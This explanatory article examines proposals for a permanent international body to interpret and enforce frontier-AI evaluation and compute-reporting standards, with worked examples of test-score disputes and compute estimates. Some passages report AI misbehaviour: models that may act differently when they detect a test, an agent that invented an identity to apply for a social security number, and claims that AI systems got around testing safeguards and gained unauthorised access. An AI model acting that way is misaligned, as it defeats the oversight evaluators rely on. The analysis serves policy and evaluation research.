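# Permanent international bodies for interpreting and enforcing shared AI evaluation and compute-reporting standards

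## What would a permanent body do, and what exists now?

A permanent international body for artificial intelligence (AI) standards would be an organisation of states with its own staff and a mandate that continues between meetings. It would oversee shared rules on testing advanced AI models and reporting the computing power used to develop them. As of December 2026, no such body exists. Governments instead cooperate through conferences, held at intervals or when needed, and through a handful of networks, expert panels and standards committees. Supporters of a permanent body argue that countries end up applying shared rules differently when each interprets them for itself and nobody checks. Sceptics reply that the rules are too new, and the leading AI powers too unwilling, for another organisation to achieve much that conferences and national regulators cannot.

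The rules concern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. An evaluation is a structured test of what such a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might give the model a replica of a company's computer network and count how many machines it breaks into. An evaluation standard is an agreed rule on how to run, score and report such a test, including how many attempts the model gets and which tools it may use.

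Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest models have taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, from the number of chips, their speed and the running time, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP carries "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. A compute report states how much compute a developer or cloud provider used or supplied, for whom and for what.

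A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves a body's member states and prepares, records or applies their decisions. Its work depends on what the members hand over to it. Some secretariats arrange meetings and circulate papers, while the secretariat of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) employs the inspectors who visit nuclear plants.

### Five jobs

Calls for "global oversight" of AI tend to conflate five jobs: writing standards, interpreting them, verifying compliance, making compliance findings and enforcing the standards. A hypothetical case shows how these jobs differ.

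Suppose forty states agree that any developer that uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP "to train a model" must file a compute report and, before release, put the model through an agreed test of its hacking ability. Writing the standards means negotiating and drafting that text, and it ends when the states adopt it.

An imaginary developer, Tarn, rents 20,000 chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they do 8 × 10¹⁸ a second, or about 6.9 × 10²³ a day. Tarn trains its new model for 116 days, using 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is under the threshold, so Tarn files no report and skips the test. But the same chips had already spent 44 days running an older model to write practice problems for the new model to learn from, which used another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If those count, Tarn used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and was required to do both.

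The agreed text does not settle whether writing practice problems is part of training a model. That is a question of interpretation, and more inspectors would not help answer it, because nobody at this point disputes the facts about Tarn's chips. If each of the forty governments decides alone, Tarn may owe a report to one government but not to another, and other developers will notice which reading is less burdensome.

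Now suppose that whoever interprets the standard decides that the 44 days count. Tarn replies that the older model ran for only 12 days, which would make the total about 8.8 × 10²⁵ and keep the company in compliance. Verification means checking that claim against independent evidence, such as the cloud provider's rental records or the data centre's electricity bills. The result is a number, probably with a margin of error.

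Somebody has to turn the number into a compliance finding, a formal decision on whether a company or state has met the standard. This takes judgement as well as arithmetic, since Tarn might argue that it finished training before anyone had ruled on practice problems, or that its home government had told it that it need not comply. Enforcement comes last and means imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit because of the breach. For example, a national regulator might fine Tarn, or the other thirty-nine states might refuse to accept its test results.

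A state gives up little by helping to draft a standard. It gives up more by accepting someone else's interpretation of it, opening its companies' records or submitting to a verdict. Different institutions could do these jobs. Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, separated two of them in September 2026 when he proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026), he pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, for technical standards and to the IAEA for verification. Biometric Update notes that such a convention would still leave open whether one country would recognise an evaluation done in another, and whether an international body would enforce anything itself or leave that to national governments.

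### What exists in December 2026

Most existing bodies work on the first job. The one closest to the actual testing of frontier models is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members set it up in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, after the government institutes that test advanced models. The members changed the name and made the UK their coordinator at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

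The announcement describes scientific cooperation in which members exchange knowledge, align their practices and work towards "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring what advanced AI can do. Members have also run joint tests and published guidance. The announcement gives the Network no authority over members or companies. One of the ten member governments coordinates the Network, rather than a staff that answers to all of them. China and India are not members.

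Formal standards come from older organisations. In March 2025 the ITU adopted recommendation F.748.44, which its backers bill as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the standard's sponsors, led by the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, are turning F.748.44 into a testing system. An ITU recommendation binds nobody until a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the ITU's standardisation bureau, calls international standards the most practical entry point for cooperation in a field where consensus is scarce. He may well be right, but a standard cannot settle who must apply it, who inspects, or what the penalty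 is for failure.

On 26 August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly established two newer mechanisms, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish assessments that synthesise existing research, according to UN News' *L'ONU crée deux mécanismes pour promouvoir la coopération* (2025). The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, but the United States immediately stressed that the panel's conclusions are not binding. When the Assembly appointed the members, the American delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial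 Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026) reports. The panel's mandate is to review evidence, and it does not test models or check what developers report.

The Dialogue is a periodic conference open to a wide range of participants. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where its co-chair Rein Tammsaar counted 170 countries, more than 4,000 participants and over 1,500 written submissions (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In the submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power, while most other groups put safety first (EIN Presswire, 2026, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*). The submissions are not a representative sample, but the difference bears on the prospects of any permanent body because a treaty needs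 governments to sign it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

The AI for Good Global Commission dates from the same week in July. It has more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. Stokel-Walker explains that its task is to widen access to AI and build trust, and that it makes no rules.

The AI summits are the clearest example of a periodic conference. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, France hosted the third in Paris in February 2025, and India hosted the fourth in February 2026. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the responsible development of AI, as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported at the time. The Seoul summit was the most productive for evaluation. Its declaration,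 reproduced in Digital Watch's *Seoul declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, welcomed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and the Network grew out of that statement.

After that, the subject changed with the host. In *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* (2025), the Norwegian government announced from Paris that it supported a French initiative on AI's energy use. Companies have signed voluntary pledges around these meetings and elsewhere, most recently President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November 2026. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that a French safety group says the call lacks teeth. Between summits, no standing office keeps the texts or decides what "responsible development" in the 2023 declaration requires.

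The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has gone furthest towards binding law. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention sets up a Conference of the Parties, in which the states that have joined consult periodically (Council of Europe, 2024). The Conference may make specific recommendations on how to interpret and apply the convention and help parties settle disputes amicably. The Council of Europe's existing secretariat assists it. Each party must report on its own implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that.

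This international body has an explicit role in interpretation, but a weak one, because its recommendations guide states without binding them. The convention's subject is also wrong for this purpose, since it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It obliges parties to manage AI risks, including by testing systems before first use where appropriate, but it contains neither a test protocol nor a compute threshold. It enters into force once five signatories, at least three of them Council of Europe members, have ratified it. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU join, in the Council of the EU's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). Ratification would not change the limits described above.

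### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The newest organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), looks most like a permanent body on paper. On 16 July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and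 the total has since reached 38.

The World AI Cooperation Organisation is still being set up. Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that China had been the first to ratify the founding agreement, and spoke of moving the preparations forward. Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree approving the agreement, so this may be only the date of Russia's approval.

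The published accounts describe the organisation's functions but not the mechanisms for carrying them out. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from an association of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists harmonising technical standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source software. The Russian account adds joint research, the exchange of technology and the alignment of national strategies. Kazakhstan's summary of the draft, in Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, refers to common approaches to governance, standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only.

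None of these summaries describes a council, a voting rule, inspectors or a procedure for ruling on disputes. The lack of detail on organs and votes proves little, because every intergovernmental organisation needs some way of taking decisions and press summaries seldom describe it. The omission of inspection and sanctions is stronger evidence that WAICO will lack those powers. A power to inspect AI companies would be its most striking feature, and it would be odd for both the Russian and Kazakh accounts to leave it out. The spokesman in Beijing emphasised practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. On the available evidence, WAICO will be a permanent organisation with some role in standards, but no known role in interpreting or enforcing them.

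### The Call for Control

Two months after the Shanghai signing, a different group of states asked for something closer to an oversight body. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), at the UN on 21 September 2026. The signatories said that over the summer AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

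The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards and to share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

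That is a modest role compared with the five jobs. The institution would write standards and "enable" verification, which could leave the checking to someone else. It would also convene states, which conferences already do, though a standing institution could do it faster. The statement does not mention interpretation, compliance findings or enforcement. The drafters may simply have left these out, since the statement fits on a page and asks states only to explore the idea. It may also be that the 22 leaders could not agree on more.

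Those 22 signatures represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign at the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The United States and China are home to most frontier developers, and Britain coordinates the Network. The statement remains open for endorsement. It has no legal force and creates no agency, threshold or testing regime, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

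António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, welcomed the Call the same day. He praised the two leaders and repeated the request for a new institution word for word, in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). He has since asked for more than the Call did. At the close of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", and that the companies that build them must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief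 calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Only governments can give a body the authority to do this, and Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump, in his September speech to the Assembly, dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would reject outright.

Some critics of the Call share its concerns about AI companies. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on undisturbed. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wants the EU and the United States to use the laws they already have, including those against computer intrusion, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.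 His objection is strongest against a permanent body that would have to wait for a treaty. It is weaker on differences in how countries interpret shared standards, because enforcing each country's existing laws more firmly would not reconcile those interpretations.

The next date in the UN calendar is 15 December 2026, when the General Assembly holds an informal plenary on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, the plenary is meant to build political support ahead of the May 2027 Dialogue. Because it is a forum for stating positions, it is unlikely to create an institution, but it will show whether the Call's request has gained any backers since September.

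### Can anyone give a binding interpretation?

The table sets out the bodies by job. It also includes the institution that the Call's signatories want states to explore.

| Body | Writes standards | Interprets them | Verifies | Makes compliance findings | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Shared methods, not binding | No | No; joint tests compare methods | No | No |
| ITU | Yes, voluntary | Can revise its own texts | Testing system under construction | No | No |
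| UN scientific panel | No; reviews evidence | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue and AI summits | Declarations only | No | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | General legal duties | Recommendations only | States report on themselves | No | No |
| WAICO | Harmonises technical standards | None described | None described | None described | None described |
| Institution in the Call | Yes | Not mentioned | "Enables" it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

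No existing body could give a ruling on Tarn's 44 days that all forty governments had to accept. The Network, the panel, the Dialogue and the summits have no such power over their own members. An ITU study group could reword a standard to cover the case, but each government that had adopted the old wording would decide for itself whether to adopt the new one. The Council of Europe's Conference of the Parties could recommend an interpretation if its convention contained a compute rule, but the convention has no such rule.

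The older institutions of international law don't currently fill this role either. The International Court of Justice can issue binding interpretations of a treaty, but only for states that accept its jurisdiction, and no worldwide treaty yet includes an evaluation protocol or a compute threshold. The UN Security Council can bind every UN member state and has debated AI, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

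The European Union is the exception. The AI Act contains a compute threshold and duties to evaluate models, and the Court of Justice of the European Union, a permanent body, can issue binding interpretations of both for all 27 member states. This shows that the job is feasible where states have already agreed to share a legal order. The court's rulings cover only EU law, but they may also affect developers elsewhere who want to sell in Europe. Stokel-Walker reports that Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy secretary-general, told a panel in July that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the present political climate, and that he expects "national frameworks applied globally" instead.

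Everywhere else, each national authority interprets its own rules, but the effects still cross borders. In June 2026 the US government, concerned about a reported way around Anthropic's safeguards, directed the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. Users abroad lost the service because of one government's assessment, and no international body had the standing to ask what evidence supported it or whether another government would have interpreted that evidence differently.

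Outside the EU, no group of states has yet adopted a common evaluation or compute rule with legal force, so a sceptic can fairly argue that a permanent body would not yet have a text to interpret. On that view, the empty columns reflect a stage of development, and it would be premature to create bodies to fill them. The case for a permanent body therefore depends on whether rules of this kind can work across borders when each government interprets them alone.

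## Why would a shared evaluation standard need an interpreter?

Government testers have already run the same tests on the same model and gotten different scores. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members share methods but cannot bind one another, has run three joint exercises to learn why.

| Date | Who took part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
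| November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, with comments from other members | Llama-3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, a multilingual test |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea joined, and the US helped with analysis | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tests (Mistral Large only) |
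| July 2025 | Singapore and the UK led; Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea joined | Unnamed: two for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking | Fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges |

The November 2024 exercise is still the clearest example of the problem, although developers have long since moved past Llama-3.1 and the testers knew at the time that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to tell good models apart. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), had three institutes run GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples first and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's run, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in America's. The teams then compared code and traced the differences to two small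 settings, the maximum length of the model's answer and how the software picked out the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

That was a bug, and colleagues who share their code can fix a bug without an interpreter. On the reading test, SQuAD2.0, the scores differed because the teams prompted the model differently, and none of them had made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions, and it scored 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team wrote detailed instructions, let the model reason step by step, spent extra time refining the prompt, and got 82.7. The teams reported the spread of scores, which is good scientific practice but little help to a government deciding whether a law that applies at 80 covers the model.

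### The choices behind a score

Prompts mattered less in later work than SQuAD2.0 might suggest. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2025 exercise. It tested agents, which are models that use software tools and work through many steps by themselves. In the hacking part, the British, Australian and EU teams changed one setting at a time. Telling one model to reason step by step lowered its average on Intercode, a set of 79 challenges, from 67.5% to 62.0%. Across all the data, though, the researchers found no significant effect from changing the prompt.

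The choice of test mattered far more. The same model averaged only 10.5% on Cybench, a harder set of 40 challenges. A standard that requires "a test of hacking ability" without naming one therefore leaves the evaluator to make the choice that affects the score most.

The score also depends on how many attempts a model gets and how the evaluator counts them. Each model had ten tries at every challenge, and one model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges on some tries but not others. Its score is 57 percentage points lower if a pass requires success on every try instead of just one. Neither rule is simply correct, because an attacker who can retry all night needs only one success, while a company that relies on the model for its own defence needs it to work every time.

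Removing one of the tools for running code had a smaller effect, because the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. With these workarounds, one model processed about 13 times as much text on Intercode as it did with the Python tool, and the other about 120 times as much. An evaluator who set a low limit on text might well have recorded failures where one with a higher limit recorded successes.

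The tests themselves caused some of the trouble. One challenge gave the wrong name for a file, and that error alone made four of ten attempts fail. The published findings also conflict on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. The main analysis shows the first model doing worse at high temperatures, but the summary attributes the decline to the other model. Anyone writing a rule on temperature from that exercise would have to ask which is right.

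Scoring produced the most persistent disagreements. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) had a language model grade the answers from the February 2025 exercise, then had people in the participating countries grade them again. The two sets of grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the human graders found 81 of a model's answers unacceptable, and the automated judge flagged only 41 of them.

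Agents made this harder. In July 2025, the judges had to assess whole sequences of actions. They disagreed with human graders in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and usually erred towards leniency. Some agents began a harmful task but paused to ask a question. The human graders failed them for partial compliance, while some judges passed them because the agents had not finished the task.

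Human graders do not always judge consistently either. Vij and colleagues describe a Korean reviewer who changed their mind on seeing the same answer again. A French and an English grader read similar replies about disabling copyright protection, and only the French grader thought them detailed enough to act on. Canadian graders threw out a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that an output can be low risk in one setting and dangerous in another, partly because of local rules and infrastructure. Still, Vij and colleagues traced over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to the models giving different answers, and only the rest to the graders.

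Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. It covers most of the choices above. The American team's extra work on SQuAD2.0 helped add between 5 and 9 points. Elicitation has no natural stopping point, so a developer who wants a low score has a reason to stop early, while an evaluator with a large budget can always try one more prompt.

Evaluators also have to decide whether to test the model or the whole product. A product may add filters, search, memory and tools to the model, so it can be safer or more capable than the model alone. Members of the Network agree that evaluators should test whole systems but have not settled how, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Even "the model" is ambiguous, since two cloud companies can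 host the same model with different limits on how much text it can handle, or with its internal numbers rounded off to save money.

### What the written guidance settles

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance document, *Best Practice* on automated evaluation. It is for independent evaluators who test models for governments and businesses, and it settles some of these questions. It recommends holding the scoring criteria and graders constant across models, but allows prompts and settings to vary, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. It also recommends refining prompts on different questions from the ones reported, and checking automated judges against human graders on a sample.

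The Network asks evaluators to document and justify many other choices, including temperature, the number of attempts, the company hosting the model, and whether safeguards were on. Good records let a reader see why two scores differ, but a government can't tell from them which score to use.

The guidance is also deliberately narrow. It leaves out agent tests, although the Network notes that many of its practices carry over to them. It also leaves out safeguard tests, in which evaluators try to break a model's protections, tests of what a model tends to do, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It does not cover how to build a new evaluation. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so evaluators who follow it fully still have no agreed way to turn a score into a decision. Members plan to address agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation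 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Much of this builds on American work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft called AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing and running tests, and analysing and reporting the results, so it goes further than the Network on what to do with a score. Researchers at Princeton University told NIST that accuracy is not enough and that evaluators should also treat a model's reliability as a separate objective. The 45 Intercode challenges illustrate the same problem, since a single average conceals whether a model fails rarely or at random.

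The European Union's rules have more legal weight. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluator set out to measure and not a flaw in the set-up, external validity means that it holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that someone else can repeat it. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) compiles practices that may help developers meet these requirements. But the British and American teams could each have repeated their SQuAD2.0 runs exactly and got 73.3 and 82.7 again. Reproducibility would make both scores trustworthy, but someone would still have to choose between them. The EU at least has a regulator that can make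 that choice and a court that can review it.

Recommendation F.748.44, the ITU standard that Chinese sponsors are building into a testing system, has the broadest aims. ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) describes it as important for consistent and comparable results across models. The standard's contents list covers understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness, with sections on test data, automated grading and manual grading, but no heading mentions elicitation or dangerous abilities such as hacking. A companion text, F.748.77, followed in December 2025 and sets out the overall workflow for an assessment.

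### Two scores and one rule

Suppose the forty states agree that extra safeguards apply to any model that scores 50% or more on a 200-item hacking test. Two competent evaluators, Arden and Birch, test a model made by Tarn, the imaginary developer. Arden uses default prompts, and the model solves 88 items, or 44%. Birch spends two weeks on elicitation, and the model solves 112, or 56%.

Each score has a 95% interval of about 7 points either side. Arden's runs from 37% to 51% and Birch's from 49% to 63%. Both intervals contain 50%, so neither result alone shows whether the model is above or below the line. The 12-point gap between the scores is probably real, because the margin on a difference between two such scores is about 10 points.

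A longer test would not help. With 400 items each margin would shrink to about 5 points, and if the scores held, Arden would be confident that the rule does not apply and Birch would be confident that it does. The states have to decide which of the two measurements they meant. Someone would have to rule on the following:

1. Does "scores 50%" refer to the model as an ordinary customer meets it, or to the best performance that a skilled user could get out of it?
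2. If it means best performance, how much effort counts? Two weeks may be too little or too much, and the text may not mention extra tools or switching off safeguards.
3. Did Birch refine the prompts on the same 200 items that it reported? The Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning. That would leave 40 to 60 for the final score, with a margin of 13 to 15 points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, so someone would have to say how they apply to a test this small.
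4. Does one success in several attempts count as solving an item?
5. Whose grade stands when the automated judge and a human disagree, and do faulty items stay in the total?
6. Is the rule about Tarn's model or about the product that Tarn sells, with its filters in place?
7. Which number should the states compare with 50%? On the scores themselves, Arden and Birch disagree. On the top of each interval, both put the model over the line, and on the bottom, both put it under.

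The last of these determines whether uncertainty counts for or against a model's developer. A regulator worried about missing a dangerous model would use the top of the interval, while one worried about burdening a harmless model would use the bottom. The size of the interval is also open to argument. In its AI 800-3 report, NIST analysed 22 frontier models on three benchmarks and found that an alternative statistical method often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

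Arden's and Birch's governments could each answer all seven questions sensibly and still reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Publishing everything would help them see why, but some evaluators cannot do that. Canada's AI safety institute argues for common principles of disclosure in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* According to UK AISI's account, the institute also accepts that evaluators should withhold sensitive details, such as test data on biological or cyber threats. An interpreter would need to see that material to rule on those tests.

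### Models that recognise tests

All seven rulings assume that a model performs in a test roughly as it would outside one, which testers cannot take for granted. In its guidance, the Network warns that a model may behave differently when its input suggests a test, and that it may recognise a test without writing anything to show it. Nobody yet has a good way to measure recognition that a model doesn't state. One agent did state it in the July 2025 fraud tasks, where it invented an identity, used it to apply for a US social security number, and described the job as a simulation.

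Models may behave differently when they detect a test, which makes some results less reliable than others. A model that solves a hard hacking problem has the ability whether or not it detected the test, as long as it did not find the answer online or in a leftover file. When a model fails, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether it lacks the ability or performed worse because it detected the test. In a test of behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help with fraud, good conduct is the doubtful result, because the model may have behaved well only because it detected the test. In both kinds of test, the reassuring result is the less reliable one, and a regulator would rely on reassuring results to allow a release.

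Evaluators can partly check this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. But if the model leaves out the reasoning that mattered, the evaluator has only the answer to go on, and a transcript that doesn't mention a test proves little. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

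An interpreter could rule that a low score never counts as a pass without other evidence, and could specify what that evidence must be. That would stop forty governments from interpreting the same low score differently. The ruling would not recover information that the test failed to capture, and a formal pass from an international body might lead people to trust a result more than the testers do.

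### Is the science too young?

Sceptics can use nearly everything above to argue against standardising now. NIST writes that consistent practices for AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", and RAND calls the field nascent. The Network took 20 months to go from its pilot to its first guidance, which covers only automated tests and mostly leaves out agents. Some of NIST's newer work points away from common tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft that helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all ones. NIST is also starting a voluntary programme to test models on data they have not seen, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that the agency has warned against reading too much into early results.

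Standardising too early has drawbacks. If states had written GSM8K into a treaty in November 2024, they would have adopted a test that its users already thought was saturated. Developers would have had a reason to train for it, and the scores would have been of little use for judging risk.

Supporters reply that a permanent body could revise its standards as the science matures, and the Network's record suggests that such revision works. After the mismatches of November 2024, the members agreed on prompts for the February 2025 hacking tests in advance, which saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). For the July 2025 exercise, they used two automated judges instead of one and, after feedback from the previous round, hid the judges' verdicts from the human graders.

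But the Network did all this without a treaty or a large permanent staff, so its record also supports the sceptics, because it shows that technical experts can improve a method by meeting regularly. However, no member can tell the others what a standard means in a disputed case. The objection that the science is immature is therefore strongest against fixed pass marks with penalties, and weaker against an office that updates a test protocol and answers questions about it.

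Better science would not settle all seven rulings either. Whether a rule is about ordinary or best performance, and who bears the doubt in borderline cases, are policy choices. The states could write those choices into the text, and they would be unwise to leave all of them to an interpreter. Technical details are harder to fix in advance. In July 2025, testers doubled the limit on how much text agents could process, from 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) to 5 million, and the agents did almost no better. Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may behave differently, in which case too low a limit would understate what they can do. If a standard contained that limit, somebody would have to notice when it became too low and decide whether results obtained under it still counted.

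## Why would a shared compute-reporting rule need an interpreter?

Developers rarely measure compute directly. They choose which operations to count and then estimate the total, and two honest people can differ at both steps. Compute reporting therefore involves judgement, even though a count looks easier to standardise than an evaluation score, which depends on the tester's choices.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

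The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × T × P × U

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, T is the time they ran in seconds, and P is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach in practice.

The second method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × W × D

W is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it processes in training, counting repeats. When the model predicts a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six per parameter per token. The formula holds for a dense transformer, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so using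 the full parameter count would overstate the compute several times over.

Suppose Tarn trains a smaller model for the European market on 10,000 chips for 30 days. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 35% utilisation. The first formula gives 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or about 9.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model is dense, with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the second formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

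The agreement is reassuring, but the first result depends heavily on the 35% utilisation figure. At 40%, the same chips would have done 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the result crosses 10²⁵ at about 39%. Utilisation varies through a run as machines fail and restart, so that figure could easily be off by a few points. Thirty days of chip time also includes any attempt that Tarn abandoned and restarted, while the token formula covers only the attempt that produced the model.

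### The rules side by side

| | EU: AI Act and guidelines | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | 10²⁶ operations, with a compute cost above $100 million |
| What counts | Work meant to raise capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | The original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Training compute; a model distilled from a covered one also qualifies if its compute cost more than $5 million |
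| Permitted error | 30% of the reported estimate | None stated | None stated |
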